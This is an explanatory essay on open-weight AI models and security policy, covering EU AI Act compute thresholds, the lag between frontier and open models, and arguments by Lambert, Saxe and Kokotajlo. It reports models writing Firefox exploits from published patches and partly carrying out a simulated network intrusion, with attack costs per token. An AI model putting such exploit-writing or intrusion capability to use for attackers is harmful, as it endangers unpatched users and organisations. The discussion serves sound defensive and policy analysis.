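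The AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models, including open-weight ones, to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Open-source developers can skip some of the other paperwork unless their model poses what the law calls systemic risk. If it does, they must also reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and test the model, including against deliberate attacks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) dates the start of enforcement to August 2, 2026.

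The law presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate is

training calculations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Training a model with 8 billion weights on 30 trillion tokens would take about 1.4 × 10²⁴ calculations, a seventh of the threshold. The strictest duties therefore apply to models like Kimi K3 and will usually not apply to those that fit on a laptop. This is sensible while small models are much weaker, but it will leave a gap in oversight if they keep gaining abilities without needing more training.

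### The months between a frontier release and a local equivalent

Since none of these controls is complete, some people expect dangerous abilities to spread whatever governments do. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, argues that governments should prepare for everyone to have a model like Anthropic's Mythos 5 running on a desktop computer. It calls keeping such models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and recommends putting more effort into securing computer systems.

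AISI describes the capability lag as preparation time for this work. Defenders with access to the best closed models can look for weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Anthropic organised such a head start in April 2026. According to *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026), the company withheld Claude Mythos Preview from commercial release and launched Project Glasswing to use the model for defence.

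The head start protects a system only if

time to get access + time to find and fix the flaw + time to install the fix < capability lag

Suppose a software company gets access to a frontier model one month after its release and spends three months finding and fixing flaws in its own software. Its customers take three more months to install the update. The customers are then protected seven months after the model's release, which is the upper end of AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models trail frontier models in hacking. A hospital that updates its equipment once a year would be exposed for months.

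Defenders have somewhat longer before the same ability fits on a personal machine. Until then, an attacker has to rent or own a server to use the model. A cloud company at least knows who is paying for a rented server, but no company has equivalent information about who is using the model on a laptop.

The lag between frontier and open-weight models helps defenders only if they use it, and a fix that users haven't installed can help attackers. When developers fix a flaw in a browser such as Firefox, they often publish the corrected code before users receive the update. An attacker can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had done this for six Firefox releases. It wrote working attacks that needed only one click from the victim, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. For a flaw with a published fix, the period of risk lasts until users install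 the update, however long the lag between models is.

Other defenders need different preparations. DNA suppliers can improve their screening, and banks can stop relying on a familiar voice to approve a payment. It is too late to prepare for fake nude images, since people can already make them at home, so the remaining options are to remove the images, help victims and prosecute offenders.

The lag could also shrink or grow. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will soon match the large jumps in hacking ability it saw in closed models in April 2026. Open-weight models might take longer than seven months to catch up, or a developer might find a shortcut.

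### How dangerous open-weight models are

In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert says he thinks people exaggerate the danger of open models. He recalls similar alarms over GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, both of which passed. He guesses that a model like Mythos has about eight trillion weights and would need around 100 data-centre chips, at about $10,000 a day, so far fewer people could pay to run it than could download it. He calls the delay before open models catch up a "total blessing" and wants critics to name specific dangers instead of calling for general bans. He thinks a country that banned open models would lose its influence over them while others kept building them.

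Lambert's argument about cost is strong for home users but weaker for criminals with some money. At 4 bits per weight, GLM-5.3 takes up 160 gigabytes, which is too much for a 128-gigabyte home machine but fits on a few rented chips. Attackers can also pay by the token to use a shared server. AISI estimates that a simulated attack using 100 million tokens cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed models it used. At those prices cost is no barrier, although the company running the server could monitor the requests. An attacker who wants both secrecy and a strong model still has to pay for a whole server.

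In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe comes to the opposite conclusion from Lambert. Saxe argues that criminals could use private agents for many parts of their work, with one person supervising a team of agents as they break into a network and spread through it. AISI's results suggest that GLM-5.2 could do only some of this. In a simulated company network with no active defenders, it kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 for the first 11 of 32 steps and then stalled. The stall is less reassuring than it would be if the model had to work alone, because human criminals could take over where it stopped.

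*It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like "AI 2027"* criticises three well-known scenarios of rapid AI progress for concentrating on a few companies and governments and leaving out open models. It argues that if a closed model is frightening in one year, an open model with the same abilities is worth mentioning a year later, when far more people can run it without safeguards. It adds that slowing the leading companies could make this problem worse, because the world would wait longer for better defences while open models caught up.

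Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied that few groups want to build a biological weapon, and that he would worry more if someone showed him ten that lacked only the expertise. He also expects progress to become so fast that a year-old model hardly matters, because far stronger systems would detect and stop anyone misusing it, though he said he was not confident in this. His second answer depends on progress being that fast and on the stronger systems being well controlled. If progress is slower, the essay's criticism stands, and forecasts that cover only data centres omit much of the risk.

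Relying on a few providers has its own dangers. Ahn argues that personal AI would reduce the concentration of power and let public agencies use AI on data they cannot share. A provider that can recall a dangerous model can also withdraw a useful one. Khawam reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence before any foreign person could use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers worldwide. This would not have affected a hospital running a model on its own computers.

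In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) wants the United States to build safer open-weight models, since most of the capable ones are now Chinese. This would preserve the benefits that Ahn describes, and developers could filter the training data before anyone downloaded the weights. But it would only work if people chose the safer models over the unfiltered ones already available. Most users probably would if the safer models were equally good at ordinary work, but someone looking for the knowledge that was filtered out would not.
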